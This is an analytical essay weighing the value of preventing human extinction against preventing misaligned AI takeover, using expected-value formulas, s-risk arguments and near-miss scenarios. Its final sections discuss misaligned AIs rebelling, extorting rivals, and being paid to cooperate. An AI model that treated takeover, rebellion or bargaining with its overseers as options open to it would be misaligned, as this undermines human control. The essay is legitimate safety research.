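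An AI that kills all humans and founds its own civilisation counts as a takeover. Preventing a point of that risk gains 0.83 when *m* is 1/6, more than for the asteroid, even though the AI leaves something of value behind and the asteroid doesn't. The gain is larger because once people have managed to align their AI systems, they no longer face the risk of takeover, which would remain after averting an asteroid. If the AI killed everyone and then broke down, preventing it would gain 1. Few people seem to expect that, and finm could hardly think of an AI catastrophe in which no AI would survive.

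The extinction formula also assumes that nobody from elsewhere would use the resources we left. In the example with aliens, what they would do after our extinction is worth 0.35, where an empty region is worth 0. If an AI-directed future is worth 1/6 on the same scale, preventing extinction gains 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40. Preventing takeover still gains 0.83, because in this example both humans and AI would keep the aliens out if they expanded from Earth. The ratio of the gain from preventing takeover to the gain from preventing extinction rises from 1.11 to about 2.1.

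| Value of an AI-directed future compared with an empty region | Ratio without aliens | Ratio when extinction is worth 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43 | 2.86 |
| 1/6 | 1.11 | 2.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

If extinction is worth *e* compared with an empty region, the two gains are equal when the AI-directed future is worth (*r* + *e*)/(1 + *r*). This raises the break-even value from 0.23 to exactly 0.5. If aliens and a civilisation from Earth would split contested resources evenly, the ratio at 1/6 falls to about 1.6, because a takeover displaces fewer aliens and a human-directed future gains less from the resources.

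In the first two rows of the table, takeover is worse than extinction, so *m* is negative when extinction is set back to 0. A commenter on *Announcing* (Tremlett, 2025), the forum's announcement of a debate on these questions, gave such an ordering. They ranked human extinction that spared other primates above a completely lifeless Earth, because the primates would probably produce another civilisation in 10–100 million years. They ranked a lifeless Earth above misaligned takeover, because they gave aliens about a 50% chance of colonising most of the space we could reach and expected to share more of the aliens' preferences than the AI's. Without aliens, they would have preferred takeover to a lifeless Earth.

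### Which worlds get saved

Both formulas assume that the worlds an intervention saves are average. But a near-catastrophe is evidence about the world it happens in. If one alert officer prevents a nuclear war, that world came close to war, which may reflect badly on the people who will go on to run it.

*Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell, 2018) was an early discussion of this problem. It considers two hypotheses about human psychology. On the first, violence keeps declining until people are permanently at peace. On the second, some anger and impulsiveness always remain and keep producing wars and mass torture. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either kind of world, so deflecting it saves an average one, while preventing war mostly saves violent worlds. If a violent humanity's future would be bad enough, war would act as a "fuse" that cuts that future off before it gets worse. Someone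 who believed this could support asteroid deflection and oppose the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to prevent nuclear war. Trammell also allowed for a milder conclusion, that both kinds of work are good but one deserves more effort.

A commenter under *Which World Gets Saved* objected that much of the risk comes from accidents, which don't show that people are violent. Trammell replied that preventing deliberate war would still save violent worlds disproportionately, even if it were only part of the organisation's work. But he accepted that much of the work should prevent accidents, and that it might not differ much from asteroid deflection after all. Another commenter thought that even a deliberate war would reveal little about the distant future, because people's behaviour depends on their circumstances and can change. This is a serious difficulty for Trammell's argument, which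 covers futures lasting millions of years and so needs a trait that makes catastrophe likely now and also persists for most of that time.

MacAskill and Trammell later put numbers on a more general version in their Forethought paper. They suppose that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. Flourishing is 19% of the value of a best feasible future in a well-run world and 1% in a badly run one, for an average of 10%. The chance of existential catastrophe is 2% in the well-run world and 38% in the badly run one. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance that they live in the badly run world is 0.38/(0.38 + 0.02), or 95%. The expected Flourishing of the world they saved is therefore

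0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%

That is about a fifth of the 10% they would have assumed.

Their example covers existential catastrophes in general, but the ranking of extinction and takeover depends on whether one of them is more concentrated in bad worlds. Takeover probably is, since careless developers and weak governments make it more likely but don't affect asteroid risk. Suppose that the asteroid risk is the same in both worlds, while the chance of takeover is 3% in the well-run world and 57% in the badly run one, which keeps the average at 30%. Suppose also that takeover is worth 0 and the Flourishing figures are still 19% and 1%. A world saved from takeover is then worth 1.9% of a best feasible future on average, while a world saved from an asteroid is worth 9.4%, even allowing for the chance of a later takeover. The value of preventing takeover relative to preventing an asteroid catastrophe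 falls from 1.43 to 0.20, so reducing asteroid risk by one percentage point becomes about five times as valuable as reducing takeover risk by one point.

Most of this effect disappears when the worlds are less extreme. If the two human-directed futures are worth 12% and 8%, and the chances of takeover are 20% and 40% respectively, the ratio is 1.30. Nobody has measured how strongly the risk of takeover correlates with a poor future, so it would be a mistake to base a ranking on the 0.20. Still, the possible correction is far larger than the difference between *m* = 0 and *m* = 1/6.

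There are also reasons to expect the opposite correlation. One that MacAskill and Trammell mention is algorithmic efficiency, or how much an AI can do with a given amount of computation. If the best possible algorithms are very efficient, dangerous AI may arrive faster, which makes takeover more likely. But each unit of computation could then also produce more value, so the worlds most in danger from AI would also have the most value to lose. They find this less convincing than the argument about badly run worlds, because it is unclear how strong the correlations are, but they call the matter debatable.

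How someone prevents a catastrophe also affects how good the surviving world is likely to be. In his replies, Trammell discusses moral circle expansion, the effort to get people to care about more kinds of beings. This effort would reduce the risk of catastrophe only by first making people better, so the worlds it saved would tend to be good ones. The same reasoning applies to AI. A last-minute technical fix that rescues a reckless company leaves the company just as reckless, while reforms that make the whole industry more careful may both prevent a takeover and improve the future that follows. A funder who expects badly run worlds to have poor futures therefore has a reason to prefer the reforms.

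The value of preventing engineered pandemics may need a separate discount. Another commenter under Trammell's post noted that if a programme against bioterrorism does stop an extinction, someone must have been able and willing to cause one, and might have found another method. Worlds saved this way may be worse at managing dangerous technology in general, including AI. If their chance of takeover is 50% instead of 30%, preventing a percentage point of extinction risk gains 0.58 instead of 0.75 when *m* is 1/6.

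A high chance of takeover also complicates the formulas because *m* may depend on *r*. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* argues that the worlds that survive are ordinary if survival is likely, but strange if it is unlikely. The strange ones may have survived because of an AI-enabled coup or terrorist attacks on data centres. Anyone who puts *r* at 90% should therefore hesitate to use an estimate of *m* from someone who puts *r* at 30%. If coups produce many of the remaining human-directed futures, the average human-directed future is probably worse, and the same AI-directed future is worth more in comparison.

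### Does alignment prevent extinction?

The symposium was part of the EA Forum's Existential Choices Debate Week, held from 17 to 23 March 2025. Readers placed themselves on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement with the statement that an extra person or grant would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction than by making the futures in which "we" survive more valuable. According to a footnote in *Announcing*, "our" referred to all intelligent life originating from Earth, so the statement was about total extinction.

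MacAskill warned on the first day that this would confuse people. Under that definition, most alignment work improves the futures in which we survive, even when its purpose is to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. He suggested asking people to choose among four activities instead, and each of them changes something different in the three-outcome model:

- Making sure that intelligent life from Earth has a future at all reduces total extinction, and gains (1 − *r*) + *rm* per point.
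- Making human-controlled futures more likely reduces takeover, and gains 1 − *m* per point.
- Making AI-controlled futures better raises *m*.
- Making human-controlled futures better raises the value of the outcome that the model scores at 1.

Tremlett had already clarified in the announcement that it would not count as extinction if conscious AI systems killed all humans and went on to live good lives. People who thought such a future likely and bad had a reason to vote "disagree". In the symposium he added that a world with many AI systems but no humans and no consciousness should count as extinction. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global halt to advanced AI development, agreed and expected AI successors not to be conscious. He therefore put the risk of extinction this century at about 90% without a well-enforced moratorium. MacAskill thought there was at least an 80% chance that many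 conscious AIs would exist after a takeover.

Owen Cotton-Barratt objected to the clarification in the week's comment thread, *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025). He didn't want the definition of extinction to include judgements about moral value, because people might go on disagreeing about what counted as extinction. He also asked what would happen if one small part of an otherwise worthless AI system had a little value. He proposed instead a debate between two pairs of MacAskill's activities. The first pair was securing any future at all and making human control more likely, and the second was making human-controlled futures better and making AI-controlled futures better. Asteroid deflection and most alignment work would then be on the same side of the debate.

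The choice of definition changes the reported risks but not the value of an intervention. Suppose that a fifth of the takeovers in the base case involve no conscious AI, and that those are worth 0. Under Tremlett's rule they count as extinctions, so the risk of extinction rises from 5% to 10.7% and the risk of takeover falls from 28.5% to 22.8%. If *m* was 1/6 before, the remaining takeovers must be worth 0.21 on average. Preventing a random takeover from the original group then gains 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.83, the same as under the original definition.

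The votes are therefore a poor guide to what people thought most worth funding, since two people could have funded the same alignment project and voted at opposite ends of the scale. Cotton-Barratt believed that AI risk deserved the most attention but voted "disagree", because he saw nearly all of that work as improving futures in which extinction is avoided. Another voter ignored the footnote, thinking it had changed the statement's ordinary meaning, and agreed fairly strongly.

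The forum user jackva thought the exercise had little practical use, since few interventions clearly serve one aim and not the other. In the symposium, the participant OscarD also found it surprisingly hard to think of good examples, because a more careful transition to superintelligence would help with both. He still expected that if total extinction mattered less than the quality of the future, work on asteroids and supervolcanoes would become a lower priority and work on the rights of digital minds a higher one. He was less sure about pandemics. He thought a pandemic was very unlikely to cause extinction without AI, but that a severe one might destroy liberal democratic institutions, or might instead leave a frightened world more willing to cooperate.

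## When a misaligned AI future is worse than extinction

A misaligned AI could make the future worse than extinction even if no aliens would ever have used the resources it takes. In that case *m* is negative because the AI's civilisation contains more bad than good. Most of the concern is about s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in both severity and probability.

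An s-risk doesn't always make a future worse than extinction. Lukas Gloor, who co-wrote that paper, gives the example of an enormous population in which 99% of people are very well off and 1% suffer greatly. Someone who thinks happiness can make up for suffering may consider this a very good future. To give *m* a negative value, they would have to believe that the bad outweighs the good on average across all takeovers.

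### Why an AI might cause suffering

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that is a side effect of some large-scale goal from suffering that powerful agents inflict on purpose. (It also covers natural processes that no agent controls, which matter less here.)

An AI could cause severe suffering as a side effect, even if it had no interest in anyone's feelings. It might build vast numbers of digital workers and scientists, some of them conscious. Pain helps animals learn, and something similar might help these digital minds do their jobs. An AI indifferent to suffering would accept any amount of it for the slightest gain in efficiency. It might also simulate evolution for research, in enough detail that the simulated animals suffer.

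Nobody knows whether such minds would have bad lives on average, or whether digital minds can be conscious at all. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, give reasons why pain may be stronger than pleasure in animals. An animal loses more potential offspring from one fatal injury than it gains from any single meal, so natural selection would have favoured making injuries feel terrible. Designers of digital minds would be under no such pressure. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also expect minds built as tools to produce much less happiness or suffering per unit of resources than minds built for the sake of their experiences. If so, the happiness and suffering an indifferent AI produced as a side effect would be small compared with the happiness a civilisation could create by trying to, and *m* would be close to 0 for anyone who weighs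 happiness and suffering equally.

Deliberate harm could be much more intense. An AI bargaining with a rival that cares about suffering might threaten to create some, and might follow through. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect agents to spend few resources this way, since everyone loses from such conflicts. Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote a critique of their article, replies that game theory offers several explanations of why rational agents can fail to reach mutually beneficial deals. An AI might also be spiteful and want others to suffer as an end in itself, unless developers manage to train this out.

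Spite is probably rare, but a few cases could change the average a great deal. Greenblatt guesses that the worst use of computation is five times as bad as the best use is good. If so, and if the human-directed future is worth 10% of the best feasible one, a future devoted entirely to the worst use would score −50 on the model's scale. If 1% of takeovers led there, they would lower *m* by 0.5. If the human-directed future were close to the best feasible one, the same 1% would lower *m* by only about 0.05.

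### The ranking when *m* is negative

The gains from moving one percentage point of probability are still 1 − *m* for preventing takeover and (1 − *r*) + *rm* for preventing extinction. When *r* is 0.3, these gains are:

| *m* | Gain from preventing takeover | Gain from preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| −0.5 | 1.50 | 0.55 |
| −1 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| −2 | 3.00 | 0.10 |
| −3 | 4.00 | −0.20 |

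At *m* = −0.5, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 2.7 times as much as reducing extinction risk by one percentage point, and at *m* = −1 it is worth five times as much. If a funder can instead cut each risk by the same proportion, the cut in takeover risk is worth about 16 times as much as the cut in extinction risk at *m* = −0.5.

Preventing extinction remains worthwhile until *m* falls below −(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is about −2.3 in the base case. Below that, the 30% of saved worlds where a misaligned AI takes over do more harm than the other 70% do good. The limit rises with the chance of takeover, from −9 when *r* is 10% to −1 at 50% and −0.11 at 90%. For someone who thinks takeover is almost certain, preventing an asteroid strike therefore lowers expected value even if takeover would be only slightly worse than extinction.

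The same formula shows that alignment work can make extinction prevention worthwhile. At *m* = −3, preventing extinction has a gain of −0.20 in the base case. If alignment researchers reduced *r* to 10%, the gain would rise to 0.60.

Ethical views affect these results as much as forecasts do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a takeover leads to 0.2 units of happiness and 0.1 of suffering, and a human-directed future to 1.05 units of happiness and 0.05 of suffering. The table shows how the results change as suffering is given more weight, with extinction valued at 0. The gains are in these units, so they can be compared within a row but not between rows.

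| Weight on suffering | Value of takeover | Value of human-directed future | *m* | Gain from preventing takeover | Gain from preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 5 | −0.30 | 0.80 | −0.38 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| 10 | −0.80 | 0.55 | −1.45 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| 30 | −2.80 | −0.45 | – | 2.35 | −1.16 |

In the last row, *m* has no meaning because its scale requires a human-directed future to be better than extinction. The interventions can still be ranked. Preventing extinction is bad because human-directed and misaligned AI futures both contain enough suffering to be worse than extinction. Preventing takeover is very good because the misaligned AI future contains more suffering than the human-directed one.

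### Gloor on downside-focused views

Gloor worked out the implications of priorities like those in the last row. He calls an ethical view downside-focused if, given the facts, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. Which views qualify depends partly on forecasts. Even a classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering equally, would be downside-focused if the future looked bad enough and nobody could do much to make it happy. But Gloor thinks classical utilitarians are right to be optimistic. He roughly estimates that a view becomes downside-focused when it treats reducing extreme suffering as 100 or perhaps 1,000 times more important than creating the best kind of happiness.

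He illustrates the difference with two possible futures, each with a 10% chance. In the first, life on Earth continues as it is now, with its present suffering. In the second, a civilisation spreads through space and fills it with suffering. Turning the first future into a paradise would prevent far less suffering than making the second one percentage point less likely. So downside-focused people should concentrate on avoiding the worst futures rather than creating the best ones.

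Another reason Gloor has doubts about preventing extinction is that surviving humans could colonise space and spread suffering to other planets. Extinction would also prevent them from relieving any suffering that already exists there, but he gives this less weight because the universe looks empty and only an unusually compassionate civilisation would try to help.

Gloor tentatively concludes that work against pandemics and nuclear war is unpromising for downside-focused people, and that some of it may be negative. Most such disasters would leave survivors, and he puts the chance that they would only delay space colonisation at roughly 80–93%. Preventing all of them would therefore make colonisation only 10–20% more likely. It would also avoid a recovery in which people might have worse values or be more inclined to start an arms race, but he doubts that these benefits fully make up for the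 extra risk from colonisation. He is a little more confident that helping civilisation rebuild after a collapse would be bad by downside-focused standards, if rebuilding were its only effect.

Other writers who give priority to suffering are also unsure about preventing extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote Brian Tomasik, who no longer supports work on existential risks other than AI. He once thought this work might prevent conflict and chaos, but came to believe that some of the risks, such as malicious biotechnology, have a real chance of killing everyone. They also quote David Pearce, who warns negative utilitarians (people for whom only suffering counts) against assuming that they should welcome extinction. He argues that only humans or their successors could end the suffering of wild animals.

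AI is an exception to Gloor's argument, because a misaligned AI would probably colonise space itself. A takeover therefore wouldn't prevent the suffering that colonisation might bring, and it would put an AI in control whose goals don't include reducing that suffering. An AI with compassionate goals might still use digital workers and simulations, but it would accept slightly less efficient ones to avoid hurting them. Gloor expects alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly good by the standards of downside-focused views if researchers pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly good if they take care to avoid them. He also recommends AI policy work that discourages races between developers, which he thinks would be exceptionally good from every perspective.

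One reply to Gloor's doubts about extinction is that we should survive first and let wiser descendants decide whether to colonise space. He thinks this would help least in the futures that need it most, because descendants who would refrain from colonising space for moral reasons would probably also colonise it well, while most of the expected suffering comes from futures in which nobody like that is in charge. Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree. In their model, if there is a 90% chance that the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option not to colonise space adds only 0.07.

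Gloor firmly rejects the idea that a negative value for preventing extinction is a reason to cause it. He imagines two altruists who both think creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering, but disagree about how good the future will be. No good could come of each trying to sabotage the other's work. People with different values have even more to gain from working together, and he thinks they should give extra weight to projects that others favour and less to projects that others oppose. Extinction is bad on most ethical views, so he accepts preventing it as part of a fair compromise. In return, because that work may do harm by downside-focused standards, he would like its supporters to offset the harm with projects aimed at s-risks. Safer AI could be central to a shared programme because both sides have reason to want it.

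A funder should therefore treat a negative gain in the tables, such as the −0.20 for asteroid deflection, as a reason to fund something else, but not as a reason to obstruct people who fund asteroid deflection.

### Whether preventing extinction is good in expectation

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) reach a more favourable conclusion than Gloor. They ask whether reducing the risk of human extinction improves the long-term future by the standards of someone who wants to increase total welfare. They include futures in which humans lose control to an AI that then colonises space, so their question is close to whether (1 − *r*) + *rm* is positive.

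They begin by imagining that today's world simply spreads through space. The value of this future is positive if they weight each animal by its number of neurons, and negative if they use the square root of that number, which gives small wild animals more influence. Because the sign depends on the weighting, they turn to what future agents will want. These agents might share the preferences we would have after careful reflection, want things we don't care about, or value exactly what we think is bad. Even a machine that wants only paperclips isn't opposed to flourishing life in itself, and there are so many possible preferences that exact opposition to ours seems very unlikely.

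The argument then depends on how much deliberate effort can achieve. A civilisation that wants happiness can design minds to experience it, while an indifferent one causes suffering only as a by-product. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect the net value of good futures to exceed the net disvalue of bad ones, though they don't claim that most futures will be good.

For people who care mainly about suffering, they add that humanity might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. They assume a 20% chance that the universe is already full of beings or things that matter morally, and that future agents would then spend 25% of their altruistic resources on reducing what is bad. They also assume that agents spend 40 times as many resources on things we would approve of as on things we would think bad. The suffering that humanity relieves is then

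0.20 × 0.25 × (1 − 1/40) ≈ 5%

of the resources in question, while the suffering it creates on purpose uses 1/40, or 2.5%. On these figures humanity relieves twice as much suffering as it causes. The authors call the inputs wild guesses and the result an upper bound.

They also argue that most work to prevent extinction prevents smaller catastrophes too, which could leave behind worse values and a more dangerous race to build AI. They estimate that the long-term benefit of preventing these catastrophes is about half that of preventing extinction. They consider the work positive on most views that judge actions by their consequences, and roughly neutral on the most sceptical view they can construct.

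DiGiovanni accepts their starting points, that the distant future matters and that we should be guided by the preferences we would have after reflection. He disagrees first about whether happiness can compensate for extreme suffering. If it always can, a world of perfectly happy people is worse than one where a huge number live in pure agony, as long as the second world also contains enough lives barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. DiGiovanni rejects it and defends views on which no amount of happiness can outweigh sufficiently intense suffering. A human-directed future that contained any such suffering could then be worse than extinction, however good it was otherwise. Many people will find this as hard to accept as the Very Repugnant Conclusion. DiGiovanni argues only that these views deserve serious weight, because every known theory in this area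 has some implausible implications.

His next objection also applies to people who don't give suffering special weight. Many longtermists believe that value is complex, so a good future needs freedom, knowledge, relationships and much else in the right combination. But intense pain is bad on its own. If both claims are right, civilisations could easily miss most of what is good while still producing plenty of what is bad. This lowers the value of a typical future, though a few excellent ones might still make the total positive.

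He also doubts that future people's good intentions would reduce suffering. Evolution and culture favour beings who want life to spread, and these beings might help aliens or animals in ways that create more lives and more misery. He therefore replaces the ratio of 40 to 1 with 10 to 1 at most. At 10 to 1, deliberate or misguided harm uses 10% of the resources and relief uses 4.5%, so humanity causes more suffering than it relieves. Harm and relief are equal at 21 to 1. Nobody can tell 40 from 10 on the available evidence, so the estimate gives little reason to expect either result.

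Brauner and Grosse-Holz also think pessimists should be less opposed to human survival, because other colonisers would probably do worse. DiGiovanni replies that they would have to do much worse. If there is a 50% chance that others would colonise the same region after our extinction, their civilisation must cause more than twice as much net harm as ours for preventing extinction to be good, or more than five times as much if the chance is 20%.

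DiGiovanni very tentatively finds it plausible that a misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would, perhaps because humans are more eager to fill space with life. This is his most troublesome claim for a funder choosing between preventing extinction and preventing takeover. If only suffering counted, and a human-directed future were worth −1 and a takeover −0.9, preventing takeover would make the outcome worse by 0.1. Gloor leans the other way, as do Brauner and Grosse-Holz, because at least some humans would want to reduce suffering. Their view seems the better guess, but it rests on intuitions about AI systems and future societies that don't exist yet.

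DiGiovanni agrees that preventing extinction is likely to be good for utilitarians who recognise a single kind of value and don't give suffering much more weight than happiness. The main disagreement is therefore ethical. Funders who share the symmetric view and expect *m* to stay above about −1 can still fund extinction prevention, though not as their top priority. Those who think that some suffering can't be outweighed should look for s-risk work to fund instead, though DiGiovanni, like Gloor, gives several reasons not to increase the risk of extinction.

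### Near misses

Alignment work might make some very bad futures more likely. Tomasik has warned about near misses, in which an AI is aligned closely enough to keep minds like ours in existence, but its remaining errors make their lives bad. An AI designed only to make paperclips would have no use for people, but one that misapplied an instruction to create as many happy people as possible might create many people in conditions that make them miserable.

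Suppose that a share *s* of the probability that alignment work moves away from takeover ends in near misses worth −5, and the rest ends in human-directed futures. The gain per point is then

(1 − *s*) × 1 + *s* × (−5) − *m*

which at *m* = 0 is 1 − 6*s*. The work becomes harmful once *s* exceeds 1/6. But it loses its lead over extinction prevention much sooner. Preventing extinction gains 0.70 at *m* = 0, so it is the better choice as soon as *s* is above 5%. With *m* at 1/6, the limit is only 1.4%. At *m* = −0.5, it is about 16%. (These limits assume that only the extra alignment work leads to near misses. If some of the takeovers that would happen anyway are near misses, their effect is already part of *m*.)

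The value of −5 is as uncertain as *s*. The table gives the share of near misses at which alignment work stops being worth doing.

| Value of a near miss | *m* = 1/6 | *m* = 0 | *m* = −0.5 | *m* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 42% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| −5 | 14% | 17% | 25% | 33% |
| −20 | 4% | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| −50 | 1.6% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

A person who gives extra weight to suffering will tend to assign a lower value to an ordinary takeover (*m*), which makes alignment work more valuable. But they will also tend to assign a lower value to near misses, which makes alignment work riskier.

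There are several reasons to think *s* could be large. Progress on alignment should bring the goals of misaligned AIs closer to human goals, and humans want a future full of conscious beings. An AI with roughly human goals is therefore more likely than one with random goals to create minds, including ones whose suffering it overlooks. Gloor mentions animals in nature simulations that people enjoy for their beauty, and characters in elaborate virtual games. He also worries about fixing a definition of suffering too early, for instance one that ignores simple, insect-like digital minds. An AI that shares human values could also become a target for extortion, since threatening people gives a rival leverage only over an AI that cares about them.

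*The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that technically successful alignment with today's flawed values could preserve our moral mistakes, or even make them permanent. In this calculation, an AI that faithfully carried out bad instructions would create a bad human-directed future, not a near miss. That lowers the average value of human-directed futures, which the model sets at 1, and makes alignment work less valuable even if *s* is zero.

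*s* may be small because a near miss requires a specific combination of failures. The AI must understand enough to preserve conscious minds, fail to understand what makes their lives good, and then stop anyone from correcting it. Gloor thinks the vast majority of flawed attempts would contain no more suffering than an ordinary takeover. They would be wasted opportunities, with a value nearer 0 than −5. *s* probably also changes as the field advances. Early progress may turn hopeless failures into near misses, but later progress should turn near misses into successes. *s* could then be negative, because the work would make near misses less likely.

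Researchers can also influence *s* through the methods they choose. Gloor favours AI systems that let people correct them, because people might then find flaws before they did lasting damage. He would also prefer early systems not to contain a full specification of human values, since a small error could turn a value into its opposite. A limited system that kept the world stable would give people more time to work out what they wanted. The 5% limit in the base case gives funders good reason to ask how an alignment project would fail, and to prefer one whose failures would leave nobody suffering.

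## Influencing which misaligned outcome occurs

Because even a careful alignment project can fail, some researchers study how to give AI systems traits, such as a lack of spite, that would make a takeover less bad. In the three-outcome model, this backup plan raises *m* and leaves the chance of takeover unchanged. If every misaligned outcome scores zero, the plan is worth nothing however well it works.

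### The spread of outcomes

Suppose that a takeover has a 60% chance of leading to a future worth 0, a 30% chance of one worth 0.5 and a 10% chance of one worth −1. The average value, *m*, is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. Rounding *m* to 0 makes little difference when a funder compares alignment with extinction prevention. Reducing takeover risk by a percentage point is worth 1.33 times as much as reducing extinction risk by a percentage point at *m* = 0.05, and 1.43 times as much at *m* = 0.

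The same approximation would badly mislead a funder considering a backup plan. Turning an outcome worth −1 into one worth 0 gains 1, as much as turning an outcome worth 0 into a human-directed future.

Takeover has a probability of 28.5% in the base case, so raising *m* by 0.01 increases expected value by 0.00285. If *m* is 0, alignment work would produce the same gain by moving 0.29 percentage points of probability from takeover to the human-directed future. If *m* is 1/6, it would have to move 0.34 points, because preventing a takeover then gains less.

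In every row of the next table, the average takeover is worth 0.05. The last column shows how far alignment work would have to reduce the chance of takeover to match a backup plan that raised the value of half of the negative outcomes to 0.

| Possible values of a takeover | Rise in *m* | Equivalent cut in takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% chance of 0, 30% of 0.5, 10% of −1 | 0.05 | 1.5 points |
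| 48% chance of 0, 50% of 0.5, 2% of −10 | 0.10 | 3.0 points |

Two funders could therefore agree on *m*, and on how alignment compares with asteroid deflection, but disagree completely about backup plans. They need to estimate how much probability a plan would shift, and between which outcomes.

They also need an estimate of the chance of takeover, since a backup plan only helps if a takeover happens. Raising *m* by 0.01 gains only 0.00095 if *r* is 10%, but 0.00855 if *r* is 90%. Preventing one percentage point of takeover gains 0.01 × (1 − *m*) in both cases. People who are pessimistic about alignment therefore have the most reason to fund backup plans.

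### Finnveden's backup plans

In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden describes several traits he would prefer a misaligned AI to have. He would much rather have aligned AI, but thinks some misaligned systems would be better than others.

One of these traits is the absence of spite. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines spite as wanting, at least in some conditions, to frustrate what others want as an end in itself, which includes vengefulness and hatred of particular groups. Making an AI less spiteful would benefit anyone it could reach, including humans, other AI systems and aliens. An AI without spite would not want to hurt them for its own satisfaction, and it would also be less inclined to fight. A spiteful AI is more willing to go to war because it values its enemy's losses, which offset some of its own.

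Training could produce spite by accident. If developers keep whichever AI scores highest in a contest, an AI can win by harming its rivals to lower their scores. A reputation for spite can also help an AI, because rivals give in to an opponent that doesn't mind a ruinous fight. An AI that imitates people may also learn to seek revenge. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests judging AI systems by their absolute scores instead of their rank, replacing some zero-sum games in training with other tasks, and removing vindictive examples from human data. Developers would still want AI systems to punish some bad behaviour, so they would need tests that distinguish spite from sensible deterrence.

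Reducing spite could be worth a lot even if spiteful takeovers are rare. A future devoted entirely to the worst use of computation scored −50 under the earlier assumptions for deliberate harm. If 1% of takeovers led to such a future, lowering that share to 0.9% would raise *m* by 0.05. At *m* = 0, this would be worth as much as cutting the chance of takeover by 1.4 percentage points.

An AI without spite might still carry out a threat to keep its credibility. Finnveden therefore also recommends research on surrogate goals. An agent with a surrogate goal really cares about something harmless, so that others threaten that instead of what it originally valued. If bargaining fails, the threatener destroys the harmless thing and spares the potential victims.

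Finnveden next considers influencing the AI's decision theory. An AI that uses evidential decision theory might have more reason to engage in acausal trade, because it would see its own cooperation as evidence that distant civilisations cooperate too. Those civilisations would benefit directly, and people on Earth have a reason to care if some of the aliens share their values or if the aliens' side of the bargain includes good treatment for humans. A bargain would also be easier if the AI had "porous" values, which distant civilisations could easily satisfy.

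On Greenblatt's figures, acausal trade would raise *m* from 1/6 to at most 1/3. Training that made an AI 10 percentage points more likely to trade this way would therefore raise *m* by up to 0.017, which is worth about as much as moving 0.6 percentage points of probability from takeover to human direction. Readers who think such trade will never happen would assign no value to this training effect.

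An AI with diminishing returns to resources would be better for anyone with enough power to resist it. An AI with linear returns values its millionth galaxy as much as its first, so it has reason to fight for all of them. An AI that values each extra galaxy less can accept a share and avoid the risk of losing everything. Humans might benefit if they had lost control of the AI but could still resist it. Rival AIs and aliens could also benefit.

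A misaligned AI with some concern for humans would mainly benefit people alive at the time of the takeover and their descendants. The AI might leave them a small utopia and use the rest of the universe for its own purposes. Finnveden points out that an AI with cosmic ambitions would give up almost nothing by doing this, since the solar system is a negligible part of what it could reach. Developers might train in some concern directly, or the AI might show it in return for good treatment of AI systems, if it had acquired a sense of justice. Humans would also fare better if the AI did not care much about what happens on Earth in the next few years, because they would then be less of an obstacle.

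This utopia would take few of the AI's resources, so it also adds very little to *m*. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use, one solar system in a galaxy of more than a hundred billion stars adds less than a hundred-billionth of the value of a human-directed future. On a person-affecting view, which counts how people who already exist fare, this might be the most valuable backup plan, while total utilitarians have more reason to work on preventing spite in AIs.

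### Paying a misaligned AI to cooperate

Elliott Thornley and MacAskill develop the idea of diminishing returns in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They propose training AI systems to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power, and then paying them for their work, so that a misaligned AI would have something to lose by rebelling.

Payment is impractical if the AI is risk-neutral. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, and has a 50% chance of conquering the universe, would refuse anything worth less than half the universe. For a risk-averse AI, Thornley and MacAskill suggest the utility function

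*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*αw*)

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and *α* sets how risk-averse it is. Utility can never exceed 1, however rich the AI becomes. Suppose that *α* is 0.01, that rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and that failure leaves the AI with nothing. Rebelling then has an expected utility of about 0.5. If the AI sees a 51% chance that humans will really pay the *x* dollars they promise, cooperating has an expected utility of

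0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*))

which exceeds 0.5 once *x* is about $394. If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is enough. An AI with an *α* 10,000 times smaller would want about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be a good price for the labour of a superintelligence.

In the model, a deal that prevents a rebellion reduces the chance of takeover and gains 1 − *m*. It can also raise *m* indirectly, since developers could pay the AI to reveal its true goals or do safety research. A risk-neutral AI might demand almost 2% of the universe to complete a task that lowered its chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that their risk-averse AI would do it for $1.99.

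Offering to pay an AI not to rebel won't work if the AI is almost sure to succeed. If it thinks rebellion has a 99% chance of success and humans have a 98% chance of paying, no promised sum is large enough, because the expected utility of payment stays below 0.98. Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit and hope to make deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could then help align their successors.

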